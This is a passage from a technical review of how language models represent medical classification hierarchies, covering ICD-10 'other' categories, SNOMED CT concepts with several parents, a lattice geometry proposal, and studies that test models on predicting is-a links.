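- 0.1/√(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.10 for an ordinary category
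- 0.1/√(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.45 for the residual one

The same error is barely visible in the first case and looks like a clear failure in the second. Errors in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to p, instead keep the cosine close to 0, even if they make up most of the refinement vector. Either way, the result depends mainly on the noise. The separate 70% samples that Park and colleagues used on WordNet don't solve this, because they catch categories whose members have nothing in common, and leftover muscle disorders share the parent's vector.

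### What "Other skin disorders" contains

The calculation assumes that all the leftover disorders are equally common, and real ones are not. Gill and colleagues sorted 16,992 Canadian ICD-10 codes into 781 groups for research on children in hospital. They kept some "other" groups for codes that fit nowhere else, while admitting that these have little clinical value. Between 2014 and 2019, hospitals in Ontario recorded 2,315 encounters in the group "Other skin disorders":

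| Diagnosis | Share of encounters |
|---|---|
| Scars and fibrosis of skin | 27.2% |
| Epidermal cyst | 25.1% |
| Disorder of skin, unspecified | 4.9% |
| Trichilemmal cyst (usually on the scalp) | 4.6% |
| Other hypertrophic disorders of skin | 4.3% |
| Follicular cyst, unspecified | 4.0% |
| Granulomatous disorder, unspecified | 3.1% |
| Localized excessive sweating | 2.8% |
| Other specified disorders of skin | 2.6% |
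| Hidradenitis suppurativa (painful lumps, often in the armpits) | 1.8% |
| All other codes | 19.7% |

Half of the ten listed codes are themselves "other" or "unspecified", so looking inside the group often leads to another vague category.

If a researcher averages over patients' notes, each disorder counts in proportion to its share. If the disorders' refinements are unrelated and each has length 1, the length of the refinement vector is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Here that is about 0.39, roughly the same as for seven equally common disorders. The vector has a cosine of about 0.70 with the refinement for scars and 0.65 with the one for epidermal cysts, so the direction for "other skin disorders" is mostly a direction for scars and cysts. A hospital with a different mix of patients would produce a different direction, even with the same definition of the category.

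"Other nervous system disorders" comes closer to the case of 25 equal members. Its most common diagnosis, a facial paralysis called Bell's palsy, accounts for only 5.9% of its 1,447 encounters, and the ten most common diagnoses together account for 42%. The same formula gives a length between 0.14 and 0.19. The group includes trouble swallowing, tremor and the fitting of devices, so it is hard to imagine what a shared refinement would represent.

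### The word "other"

The words "other" and "other specified" occur in titles in every chapter, so a probe on titles could find a direction for those words. That direction would pick out residual categories even if the model encoded nothing about what those categories exclude. A probe on codes could use a similar shortcut, because in ICD-10 an 8 after the decimal point often marks "other specified" and a 9 often marks "unspecified", as in M62.8 and M62.9. ICD-11 uses the letters Y and Z for the same two categories.

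No published probing result isolates this effect for residual titles, but Yuan and colleagues show that a model can rely heavily on wording. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a clinical note and asked it to choose between the correct code and its siblings. It chose correctly 88.3% of the time when the options were listed only by title, and 82.5% when they were listed only by code. In another example, a model first proposed a code for an abnormal lead level when the correct code was "Abnormal finding of blood chemistry, unspecified". A checking step then changed the proposal to "Finding of unspecified substance, not normally found in blood". Yuan and colleagues consider the new answer closer in meaning, but it also shares the word "unspecified" with the correct title.

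A simple control would replace each residual title with the names of the disorders that the index assigns to it. For M62.89, the inputs would include "amyotonia" and "scar of muscle" instead of the title. If the probe no longer groups these disorders together, its earlier success came from the title.

### Dropping, merging or keeping residual categories

Dropping every residual category is the simplest option for a probing study, but it can remove good labels. For example, deleting M62 and M62.8 along with everything below them also deletes rhabdomyolysis, sarcopenia and back spasm. With patient records, the loss can be severe. Leaving out both the "other" and the "unspecified" codes would remove 42% of the kidney cases that Wan and colleagues list.

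Merging residual categories into their parents, as the ICD Ontology does with "other specified" classes, keeps these cases. A note with the code M62.89 or M62.9 then counts as an example of a muscle disorder but of no particular kind, which is true of both codes. Named disorders move up to the nearest ancestor with a positive definition, so muscle spasm becomes a direct child of "Disorders of muscles". Every remaining link is an is-a link. However, back spasm moves from the sixth level to the fourth, and this shallower hierarchy loses some of the depth that made ICD attractive for the study.

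The third option is to keep residual categories as a negative control, where a sound method should find no shared refinement. For each category, the researcher splits the member disorders into two halves and computes a refinement vector from each half, using a separate estimate of the parent for each. The two vectors should point in similar directions for a real category and have a cosine near 0 for a residual one. The researcher has to split by disorder, not by patient. If both halves of "Other skin disorders" contained scars and cysts in the same proportions, their vectors would agree almost perfectly and the category would look real.

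Merging is the best choice for the main test because it keeps all the patients while removing labels that no model should have to reproduce. Adding the control takes little extra work, since it uses the same notes or names as the main test. If a method finds as strong a shared refinement in M62.89 as in its named siblings, there is little reason to trust the method's positive results for those siblings.

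## Lung infections and the multiple parents of SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT avoids residual categories, but its concepts can have several parents, and the published tests of hierarchical linearity allow only one. A concept with two parents is compatible with hierarchical orthogonality, though it may look like evidence against linearity. However, several common ways of scoring a probe do not work for such concepts.

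### The parents of a lung infection

The concept "Infectious disease of lung" has two parents, "Disorder of lung" and "Lower respiratory tract infection", according to TermHub's *128601007 Infectious disease of lung*, which reproduces a July 2022 subset of SNOMED CT. A June 2026 copy in the Health Data Gateway, a British catalogue for health research, also shows two parents, including "Lower respiratory tract infection". Both parents are in turn children of "Disorder of lower respiratory system", so the four concepts form a diamond:

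| Concept | Where the disease is | What kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder of lower respiratory system | Lower respiratory tract | Any |
| Disorder of lung | Lung | Any |
| Lower respiratory tract infection | Lower respiratory tract | Infection |
| Infectious disease of lung | Lung | Infection |

One parent narrows the site, the other narrows the process, and the child does both.

Such overlaps are common. In the Health Data Gateway's copy of SNOMED CT, "Lower respiratory tract infection" has three parents, and each of its ten children has at least two. One of those children, a blockage of the airways caused by the fungus Aspergillus, has seven parents.

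### One chapter per disease in ICD-10

In SNOMED CT, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and pulmonary tuberculosis are all children of "Infectious disease of lung". ICD-10 puts most pneumonias in the respiratory chapter (J00–J99) but respiratory tuberculosis in the chapter on infections, with codes such as A15.9, according to a list from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. *Diseases of the Respiratory System* reproduces a note at the start of the American respiratory chapter that excludes the infectious diseases coded A00–B99.

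*Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* (Nyström, Vikström and colleagues, 2010) traces the split to a scheme that William Farr proposed in 1855, which had one group for epidemic diseases and another for local diseases arranged by site. A lung infection fits both groups, but ICD-10 allows it only one chapter.

The official map between the two systems has the same problem. It maps "Infectious disease of lung" to J18.9, unspecified pneumonia, according to Nictiz's page *infectie van long (aandoening)* in the Dutch terminology browser. A researcher who used the map to assign ICD chapters to SNOMED CT concepts would put this concept in the respiratory chapter but its child, pulmonary tuberculosis, in the chapter on infections.

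Nyström and colleagues measured how often a disease would fit more than one chapter of a Swedish primary-care version of ICD-10. They matched 958 of its 972 categories to SNOMED CT concepts, and 18 of its 20 chapters to broader ones. They then assigned each matched category to every chapter whose concept was either the category's own concept or one of its ancestors. This placed cholera under both infections and the digestive system, and an abscess beside the tonsils under both the respiratory and digestive systems.

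Most categories stayed in their original chapter, and many gained others. The musculoskeletal chapter, for example, also included 55% of the injury categories. ICD-10's exclusion notes, which list diseases that would fit a chapter but are classified elsewhere, explain most of the overlaps. They don't explain why 19% of the mental disorders also appeared under the nervous system. Extra parents are not always an improvement. Vascular dementia appeared in four chapters, and its place in injury and poisoning looks more like a quirk of the January 2007 edition than a real medical relationship.

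Sarcoidosis ended up in no chapter because the SNOMED CT edition that the researchers used classed it as a "Multisystem disorder", which has no matching chapter. The disease causes clumps of immune cells to form in the organs, most often in the lungs and the lymphatic system. ICD-10 puts it in the chapter on blood and certain immune disorders (D86). ICD-11's definition, reproduced in CISMeF's *Sarcoidosis*, calls it a multisystem disorder, as SNOMED CT does, and adds that virtually every organ may be involved. "Disorder of lung" would be a false parent, since an is-a link has to hold for every case and some patients have sarcoidosis only in other organs. A language model that represents sarcoidosis as close to lung diseases would match neither hierarchy, even though that representation would be accurate for the typical patient.

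Nyström and colleagues cite Straub and colleagues, who argue that a tree, which places each disease in a single chapter, usefully reduces information for people who would otherwise have too much of it. But a tree also hides any property it isn't organized by. The chapter label for pneumonia leaves out the infection, so a probe's score on that label doesn't measure whether a model represents the infection.

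### How software finds the parents

SNOMED CT's editors write a definition for each concept, and a program called a classifier works out which is-a links follow, including links to parents the editors did not enter. SNOMED International's *Stated and Inferred Concept Definitions* calls the editors' statements the stated view and the classifier's output the inferred view.

For the lung infection, the reasoning goes like this:

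1. The definition requires a site in the lung and an infectious process. The concept is "defined", which means that any disease meeting both conditions is a lung infection.
2. "Disorder of lung" requires only the site, so every lung infection qualifies.
3. "Lower respiratory tract infection" requires an infectious process somewhere in the lower respiratory tract. The lung is part of that tract, so every lung infection qualifies here too.
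4. The broader concept "Infectious disease" also follows, but the classifier leaves out this link because it is already implied by the link to "Lower respiratory tract infection".

The two views can differ greatly. In SNOMED International's *Appendix D*, the editors give keyhole hernia repair a single parent, "Procedure", and the classifier replaces it with four: "Hernia repair", "Laparoscopic procedure", "Endoscopic operation" and "Surgical repair procedure by device". *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (López-García and Schulz, 2016) gives the example of a kidney tumor, which the editors define as a neoplastic disease located in the kidney. The classifier adds "Kidney disease" as a parent.

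The inferred view is the better ground truth, and SNOMED International recommends it for moving between parents and children. The stated view has fewer parents, which may appeal to a researcher who wants a simple label hierarchy. But scoring against it would count a probe as wrong for placing keyhole hernia repair under "Hernia repair" instead of directly under "Procedure".

The quality of inferred links depends on the definitions behind them. Some concepts are "primitive", meaning their recorded attributes don't distinguish them from similar concepts. "Atypical appendicitis" is primitive because its attributes, an inflammation located in the appendix, fit any appendicitis. The classifier can find parents for a primitive concept, but it cannot infer from attributes alone that another concept belongs below it. Nyström and colleagues found that only 13% of all concepts in the 2007 edition were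 fully defined, compared with 63% of the common concepts (and their ancestors) that they studied.

Editors also define concepts in different ways. López-García and Schulz sorted the stated definitions in the January 2015 edition by the types of attribute they use and found 852 patterns, over 30% of which occurred only once. A sample of 50 of these one-off definitions contained omissions, redundancies and inconsistencies. An omitted attribute can mean a missing is-a link, so the number of parents a concept has depends partly on who defined it and how thoroughly. The classifier doesn't catch a wrong parent either, because SNOMED CT's logic can't express that two concepts exclude each other.

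### Right angles with two parents

For a parent p and a child c, hierarchical orthogonality means that p · (c − p) = 0, or

p · c = p · p

With the parent fixed, this is one linear equation for the child. A second parent adds a second equation, and two such equations usually have a solution. Take the parents (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and call the child (x, y):

- First parent: x = 1
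- Second parent: 0.6x + 0.8y = 1, so y = 0.5

The child is (1, 0.5). Its refinement vectors are (0, 0.5) from the first parent and (0.4, −0.3) from the second. Their dot products with those parents are 0 and 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so each refinement vector is perpendicular to its parent.

The lung diamond works the same way in three dimensions. Let the first coordinate stand for disorders of the lower respiratory system, the second for a site in the lung and the third for infection:

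| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Disorder of lower respiratory system | (1, 0, 0) |
| Disorder of lung | (1, 1, 0) |
| Lower respiratory tract infection | (1, 0, 1) |
| Infectious disease of lung | (1, 1, 1) |

The step from "Disorder of lung" to the child is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the vector for "Disorder of lung", (1, 1, 0). The step from "Lower respiratory tract infection" to the child is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to that parent's vector, (1, 0, 1). The step from the top concept to the child is (0, 1, 1), which is also perpendicular to the top concept's vector, (1, 0, 0). The child's vector is the sum of the common ancestor's vector and both refinements, as the medical definition would suggest.

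The equations can conflict if one parent's vector is a combination of the others. In the two-dimensional example, a third parent at (0, 1) would require y = 1, but y is already 0.5. In a language model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, the seven parents of the Aspergillus concept leave 2,041 dimensions free if none of the seven is a combination of the others.

Multiple parents therefore neither refute linearity nor make the test hard to pass. If each concept vector is the plain average of its members, the arithmetic that gave right angles for made-up WordNet categories applies to every category that contains the child. A random set of diseases inside two larger random sets would pass the test with both. A test on SNOMED CT therefore needs separately drawn members for the child and for each parent, like the 70% samples in the WordNet control.

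### Scores that assume a single parent

Many probes are scored by whether the correct parent ranks first. In the two-dimensional example, the child's dot product with each parent is 1, so random noise decides which parent ranks first. If the answer key lists only one of them, a perfect representation is marked correct half the time. If the parents' vectors differ in length, the longer one gets the higher score, because p · c = p · p. Under hierarchical orthogonality, a more specific concept has a longer vector than the concepts above it, so the probe would favor the more specific parent whichever one the key lists.

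A related problem affected a study of SNOMED CT. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on matching phrases in Thai medical records to SNOMED CT concepts. SNOMED CT has two concepts for a common stroke scale, one as an assessment scale and one as an observable entity. The answer key allowed only one concept per phrase, so a model that chose the other was marked wrong. When closely related concepts also counted as correct, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 44.7% to 54.6% and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 38.6% to 53.1%. Part of this gain came from accepting answers that were too broad or too narrow, so the gain overstates the effect of duplicate places in the hierarchy.

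When a concept has several parents, a probe can be scored by counting any true parent as correct or by checking whether all the true parents rank above all the other candidates.

If a researcher instead cut SNOMED CT down to a tree, as earlier tests did with WordNet, the choice of parent would change the correct answers:

| Parent kept for "Infectious disease of lung" | Is it a disorder of the lung? | Is it a lower respiratory tract infection? |
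|---|---|---|
| Disorder of lung | Yes | No |
| Lower respiratory tract infection | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows each contain a medically false "no", and the same error affects any concept that the tree leaves below lung infection. The Health Data Gateway's copy of SNOMED CT lists 36 direct children of lung infection.

A fixed rule for choosing the parent, such as Nava and Wyart's rule of keeping the deepest position, doesn't help much, because depth in SNOMED CT depends partly on how finely the editors divide the body. Find-A-Code's *Disorder of lung 19829001* lists a six-step path from the root through the trunk, upper trunk and thorax, and a five-step path through the respiratory system. If the editors added another body region to one path, the rule could keep a different parent, even though nothing had changed in medicine.

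Distances depend just as much on which parents the tree keeps. In SNOMED CT, "Infectious disease of lung" is one step from its parent "Disorder of lung". If the tree keeps only its other parent, "Lower respiratory tract infection", the shortest route goes up to "Disorder of lower respiratory system" and back down, which takes three steps. If "Lower respiratory tract infection" in turn keeps only "Respiratory tract infection" as its parent, the route takes at least five. Under the formula that Nava and Wyart fitted to WordNet, the expected co-occurrence score falls about twelvefold with every two extra steps. Comparing these predictions with a model's vectors would therefore mostly test which links had been deleted.

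Multiple parents also undermine the idea that each branch has directions of its own. In Nava and Wyart's tree, the contrast between birds and fish disappears outside the animal branch, but the contrast between infectious and noninfectious disease also applies outside the lung. A kidney infection is closer to pneumonia than to emphysema because both are infections. A model could sensibly use one direction for infection in every organ. It would then fail a test that requires a separate subspace for each branch, even though its representation would be linear and use fewer directions.

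### Concepts as intersections of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry based on formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that starts from a table of objects and their attributes rather than from a tree. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they have in common. Adding attributes can only shrink the set of objects, so a concept with more attributes lies below one with fewer. Any two concepts have a "meet", which contains the objects that belong to both, and a "join", the most specific concept that covers both. An ordering with these two operations is a lattice.

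Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m in the model's vector space and a threshold τ_m. An object with the vector v has the attribute if v · d_m ≥ τ_m, which means that it lies on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with the attributes Y is the region where all the conditions hold:

R(Y) = {v : v · d_m ≥ τ_m for every m in Y}

"Disorder of lung" would be the region on the lung side of one boundary, and "Infectious disease of lung" would be the part of that region that is also on the infection side of a second boundary. A concept can have two parents because a region can lie inside any number of larger ones.

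The paper's main theorem is that these attributes produce a complete lattice. Any table of objects and attributes produces one, a fact the proof itself relies on, so the theorem would also hold for random directions and thresholds. Only the experiments can provide evidence about language models.

Xiong tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five areas of WordNet. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed them ("can fly", "lays eggs") and decided which objects have them. The first experiment measured how well a direction and a threshold recover each attribute. The second predicted is-a links by checking whether one concept has the attributes that are strong in another. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B:

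| Area | Attributes: fitted directions | Attributes: plain averages | Attributes: random | Is-a links: fitted directions | Is-a links: plain averages | Is-a links: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
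| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

The fitted directions carry information about attributes and predict many is-a links. As the paper states, they are not always better than the averages. For plants in Mistral-7B, the fitted directions scored 57.1 on is-a links and the averages scored 60.5. Using one language model's judgements as the answer key for others is also somewhat circular.

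The formula for is-a links compares two concepts' attribute profiles. If π_A(m) is how strongly concept A projects onto attribute m, then

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x). The weight φ is large for attributes that are strong in B, and σ is large if A has them too. Suppose that the only attributes are "in the lung" and "infection". After rescaling to length 1, a lung infection has the profile (0.71, 0.71) and a lung disorder that is typically not an infection has (0.71, −0.71). The inclusion of the infection in the disorder is 0.67, and the reverse is 0.50, so the score has the right direction. The gap shrinks as attributes are added, because the rescaling makes each entry smaller. With a hundred equally strong attributes, every entry is 0.1 or −0.1, and all scores fall between 0.475 and 0.525.

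In a third experiment, Xiong took 200 pairs of concepts in each area and ranked candidate words by how well they matched each pair's meet or join. The method ranked WordNet's answers higher than either baseline did. The printed examples of joins are reasonable, such as "predator" and "canine" for dog and wolf. The meets are less convincing. The top words are "horse", "pony" and "stallion" for horse and zebra, and "eagle", "falcon" and "hawk" for eagle and falcon. No animal is both a horse and a zebra, so the correct meet is empty, but the method returned similar animals.

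### Whether the lattice suits SNOMED CT

The lattice fits SNOMED CT's defined concepts better than a tree does, since the classifier already derives their parents by comparing attributes. SNOMED CT would also test the hypothesis better than WordNet, because medical editors chose its attributes, so the ground truth wouldn't depend on GPT-4o, and because many of its meets are named diseases. For example, the meet of "Disorder of lung" and "Lower respiratory tract infection" is "Infectious disease of lung", whereas the meet of horse and zebra is empty. Xiong did not test SNOMED CT, so we don't know how well the method would work on it.

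The match has two limits. Primitive concepts lack the attributes that would separate them from their neighbors, so a region built from their attributes would be too large. A plain list of attributes also doesn't show which ones belong together. SNOMED CT puts related attributes in numbered groups, and in TermHub's record of the lung infection, the lung and the infectious process are in the same group. Without the groups, an infected lung combined with a kidney tumor would have the same four attributes as an infected kidney combined with a lung tumor, so both would be the same region in Xiong's model.

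Names are a further difficulty because "Infectious disease of lung" states both of its attributes, whereas the word "eagle" doesn't contain "can fly". Xiong averages the vectors of all the tokens in a name, so the words alone could produce much of the expected geometry.

A fair experiment could fit the lung direction on noninfectious diseases and the infection direction on diseases outside the lung, then check whether pneumonia and tuberculosis, whose names contain neither "lung" nor "infection", lie beyond both thresholds. Neither direction would have been fitted on a lung infection, so success would mean that the model combines the two attributes as SNOMED CT's definition does.

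## Predicting SNOMED CT's is-a links with language models

Several studies have tested whether language models can predict SNOMED CT's is-a links, which is a simpler question than whether those links appear as linear geometry. The model gets two names, such as "viral pneumonia" and "pneumonia", and must decide whether the first is a kind of the second. Published scores range from about 0.2 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers posed the question, which false pairs they chose, and what SNOMED CT leaves out.

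### Retraining an encoder on the hierarchy

In *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) extracted 364,352 concepts and 420,193 direct is-a links from the December 2023 release of SNOMED CT. Another 2,775,696 indirect links, to more distant ancestors, follow from these. The researchers trained on 90% of the direct links and tested on 5% of the direct and 5% of the indirect ones, so about 87% of the true pairs in the test were indirect.

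Each true pair has ten false counterparts, made by replacing the parent. Random negatives replace it with any concept that is not an ancestor of the child. Hard negatives mostly use the child's siblings, which are much closer to the child in meaning.

He et al. first removed the tag that ends each full SNOMED CT name and gives its branch, as in "virus (organism)". Because is-a links don't cross between the top-level hierarchies, a model could have rejected "virus (organism)" as a kind of "pneumonia (disorder)" just by comparing the tags. The tags would have helped mainly in rejecting random negatives, because siblings usually have the same tag.

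The main comparison used all-MiniLM-L12-v2, an encoder with 33 million parameters that turns a piece of text into a single vector. The researchers tested it in three forms:

- Untouched, with a sentence template and a similarity threshold.
- Fine-tuned, with an added linear classifier and further training on the known links.
- Retrained in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more and more room toward its edge. Training pulls each child toward its parent, pushes it away from false parents and keeps the parent closer to the center.

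The hyperbolic version scores a pair by

s = −[d(child, parent) + λ(‖parent‖ − ‖child‖)]

where d is the distance between the two, ‖ ‖ is the distance from the center and λ is a weight chosen on validation data. The score is high if the two concepts are close together and the parent is nearer the center. Swapping the two names flips the sign of the second term, so the score depends on which concept is the parent.

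The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) with recall (the share of true pairs accepted). The last two columns recalculate them for one false pair per true pair, assuming that the model accepts the same proportion of each kind:

| Method | Random negatives | Hard negatives | Random, one per true pair | Hard, one per true pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
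| Accept every pair | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Untouched encoder | 0.297 | 0.213 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.888 | 0.743 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Hyperbolic retraining | 0.954 | 0.899 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The recalculation matters because other studies use fewer negatives. With random negatives, the untouched encoder accepted 44.3% of the true pairs, and 22.4% of the pairs it accepted were true. So for every 100 true pairs it accepted 44 of them, along with about 153 of the 1,000 false ones. With only 100 false pairs it would have accepted about 15, and F1 would have nearly doubled without any change in the model. (A threshold chosen for the new ratio could raise it further.)

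### A template is not a probe

Before retraining, the encoder did about as badly on WordNet. From this, He and colleagues conclude that models like it have limited hierarchical knowledge before retraining, but their method can't establish this. It compares the vector of "viral pneumonia is a pneumonia" with the vector of the same sentence after a blank token replaces the parent, pneumonia. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as an is-a link.

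Only the threshold is fitted to data. The encoder's developers trained it to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and there is no clear reason why a sentence with a blank should be more similar to a true statement than to a false one. A linear probe could find information along a direction that overall similarity would miss. Fine-tuning is not linear probing either, because it changed the encoder as well as the classifier. The fine-tuned encoder's score of 0.888 and the hyperbolic version's 0.954 therefore measure what the encoder can learn from SNOMED CT, not what it represented before fine-tuning.

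*NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same unmodified encoder to the December 2023 release, but compared the two names alone instead of two sentences. With one random negative per true pair, its F1 was 0.930, compared with the template's recalculated 0.56. The test pairs differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Still, a score of 0.930 doesn't show that the encoder represents is-a links, because a method that only detects related names can do very well against random negatives. When Yang and colleagues used hard negatives, which lie within four steps of the true parent, the score fell to 0.665, no better than accepting every pair. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it gives "pneumonia is a viral pneumonia" the same score as "viral pneumonia is a pneumonia", but random and sibling negatives rarely test for this error.

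He and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative about what the encoder had already learned. They retrained a copy on WordNet alone, which has only 605 entries under "disease", and tested it on the Disease Ontology, a separate hierarchy with over 10,000. It reached an F1 of 0.704 with random negatives, compared with 0.389 for the original encoder with the template. Most of those diseases can't have been in WordNet, so the retrained encoder must have used something from its original training or the words in the names.

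### Asking a chat model directly

In *Using Generative Large Language Models for Hierarchical Relationship Prediction in Medical Ontologies*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prompted eight open chat models to act as an ontologist and predict whether one concept was a subclass of another. The best, OpenChat 3.5, scored 0.96 on clinical findings and 0.95 on procedures without training on SNOMED CT for the task. A BERT model that the researchers had previously trained for the task scored 0.89 and 0.85.

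The clinical findings test had 4,287 true pairs and 4,287 random negatives. One negative paired dementia with ecthyma, a skin infection, and rejecting that pair takes little detailed knowledge of the medical hierarchy. The true pairs involved concepts added in SNOMED CT's 2018 release. These concepts were new to the BERT model, but OpenChat's training data could have included them because SNOMED International had published them years before OpenChat existed.

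The 0.96 is a macro F1 over the true and false pairs. It isn't directly comparable to the 0.954 from hyperbolic retraining because the tests used different ratios of false to true pairs. If OpenChat got 4% of each kind of pair wrong, its F1 with ten false pairs per true pair would be about 0.81.

Four of the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.33. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets 0.33 on this test, since its F1 is 0.67 for one kind of pair and 0 for the other. These four probably did that. WizardLM rose from 0.33 to 0.83 when the prompt included five worked examples. Zephyr rose from 0.39 to 0.88 when the prompt also told it to define both concepts and consider whether the first was narrower. A few added sentences can't have taught these models thousands of medical relationships, so low scores weren't always due to a lack of knowledge.

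Newer models don't always score higher. Yang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B without letting it reason before answering, and it got an F1 of 0.773 with random negatives and 0.733 with hard ones. The true pairs were the same in both tests, so the small difference suggests that the model's errors were mostly rejections of true links. If it accepted no random negatives, an F1 of 0.773 means it rejected 37% of the true pairs.

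NeurOWL, the system the paper introduces, breaks the question into smaller steps. To decide whether A is a kind of B, it searches for a concept C between them and prompts the model about the missing step. Using the same Qwen model, and the untouched encoder to shortlist candidates for C, NeurOWL raised F1 to 0.970 with random negatives and 0.856 with hard ones. In one case, the model rejected a true link when prompted directly, but accepted it after the system found the concept's direct parent, whose name included the location of a valve in the tear duct. NeurOWL also uses the links that remain in SNOMED CT after the researchers removed 5% of its statements, so part of the gain comes from the hierarchy itself.

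Serrano and colleagues tested several open models on SNOMED CT's is-a links. The models often recognized true links but struggled when the parent and child were reversed. Prompting them to reason step by step improved their answers considerably.

### How much the names reveal

Removing the branch tags leaves a larger lexical shortcut, because many SNOMED CT names contain the name of a parent. In *A deep learning approach to identify missing is-a relations in SNOMED CT*, Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues (2022) searched the clinical findings in the September 2019 US edition for pairs in which every word of one name also appeared in the other, such as "Chronic osteomyelitis" and "Chronic osteomyelitis of right ankle".

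They found 24,407 such pairs with an is-a link and 10,820 without one. A rule that always makes the longer name the child would therefore match SNOMED CT for 69% of these pairs.

The 24,407 linked pairs would be about 5% of the 511,767 direct is-a links that Zheng, Min and colleagues (2020) counted in the January 2018 international release, in *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*. The share must be higher among clinical findings alone, since all the pairs come from there. Full containment is a strict test. "Infectious disease of lung" fails it with its parent "Disorder of lung", although the two names share the key word "lung".

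Random negatives make the shortcut look even better. There are billions of possible pairs of clinical findings, so a random false pair is almost never one of the 10,820 in which one name contains the other. A rule that accepts only full containment would have nearly perfect precision against random negatives but would miss most true links. A looser measure of overlap would catch more of them. None of He and colleagues' baselines counts shared words, so it is unclear how much of their encoder's success depended on anything else.

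Their results are consistent with the model relying partly on shared words. The fine-tuned encoder scored about the same on WordNet with random and hard negatives (0.627 and 0.644), but on SNOMED CT it scored 0.888 with random negatives and 0.743 with hard ones. Shared words help distinguish a true parent from a random concept, but much less from a sibling with a nearly identical name. He and colleagues attribute the higher scores on SNOMED CT to its more precise names and better organized hierarchy, which is compatible with this explanation.

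The exceptions to the containment rule would make better test questions:

| Longer name | Shorter name | Why the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acute gastric ulcer with hemorrhage but without obstruction | Acute gastric ulcer with obstruction | "Without" reverses the meaning |
| Single coronary artery fistula | Single coronary artery | A fistula is an abnormal connection, a different thing from the artery |
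| Contusion of head and/or neck | Contusion of neck | The shorter name is the child |

Abeysinghe and colleagues' classifier got the first two pairs wrong, even though it also used the hierarchy and the concepts' logical definitions. Testing models on such pairs, and on true links between names that share no words, would distinguish medical knowledge from word matching far better than testing them on random negatives does.

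### Missing, wrong and redundant links

Abeysinghe and colleagues were looking for mistakes in SNOMED CT. They set aside most of the unlinked pairs with "and" or "or" in the longer name, which left 8,804 pairs. Their classifier flagged 1,661 of these as probable missing links. Two experts, both among the paper's authors, reviewed 230 of the flagged pairs and agreed that 192 (83%) were true is-a links. For example, SNOMED CT had no link from "Aneurysm of conjunctiva" to "Aneurysm". By September 2022, 513 of the 1,661 links had appeared in the US edition, which supports the experts' judgement.

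The pairs that the classifier didn't flag are more surprising. The experts reviewed 50 of them and accepted 24 as true links. Applying both rates to the full set gives

0.83 × 1,661 + 0.48 × 7,143 ≈ 4,800

or about 55% of the 8,804 pairs. With only 50 pairs in the second sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 66%. This also changes the verdict on the containment rule. Adding 4,800 correct predictions raises its precision from 69% to about 83%, even if all the pairs that the researchers set aside are false.

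That 55% applies only to pairs with overlapping names. Compared with the roughly half a million links that SNOMED CT does have, 4,800 missing ones would be about 1%. No one has measured an overall error rate, because checking every concept is impractical and, as Zheng and colleagues explain, auditors concentrate on concepts that are likely to have errors. The results of several audits give a sense of each problem:

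| Defect | Audit results | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | 812 confirmed in six audits, 368 fixed by September 2023 | A correct "yes" counts as an error |
| Wrong link | 67 confirmed in one audit, 19 fixed by September 2023 | A correct "no" counts as an error |
| Redundant link | 372 of 476,226 links (0.08%) in September 2015 | A more distant ancestor counts as a direct parent |

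The first two rows come from *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The 812 links include only those that experts confirmed in random samples of the candidates, so the audits' full lists must contain more. Hao and colleagues also showed that a search of patient records for a concept misses the patients recorded under any child whose is-a link to it is missing.

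In *FEDRR*, Xing, Zhang and Cui (2016) counted 372 redundant links, which are direct links between concepts that a longer path already connects. Of these, 358 skip just one concept. Redundant links aren't false, so they are harmless in tests of whether one concept is a kind of another. They matter a little for tests of refinement vectors, because a link to a grandparent then counts as a single step.

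The extract used by He and colleagues may have lost links in addition to those already missing from SNOMED CT. It has 1.15 direct parents per concept, compared with 1.50 in Zheng and colleagues' counts for 2018. It also has only 3.2 million true pairs, direct and indirect combined, although Xing and colleagues found 5.5 million in a smaller edition from 2015. The most likely explanation is that the conversion to another file format, or the reasoning step after it, left out some inferred links. If so, some of the pairs labelled false in the experiment were true according to SNOMED CT itself.

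### When an unlisted pair is true

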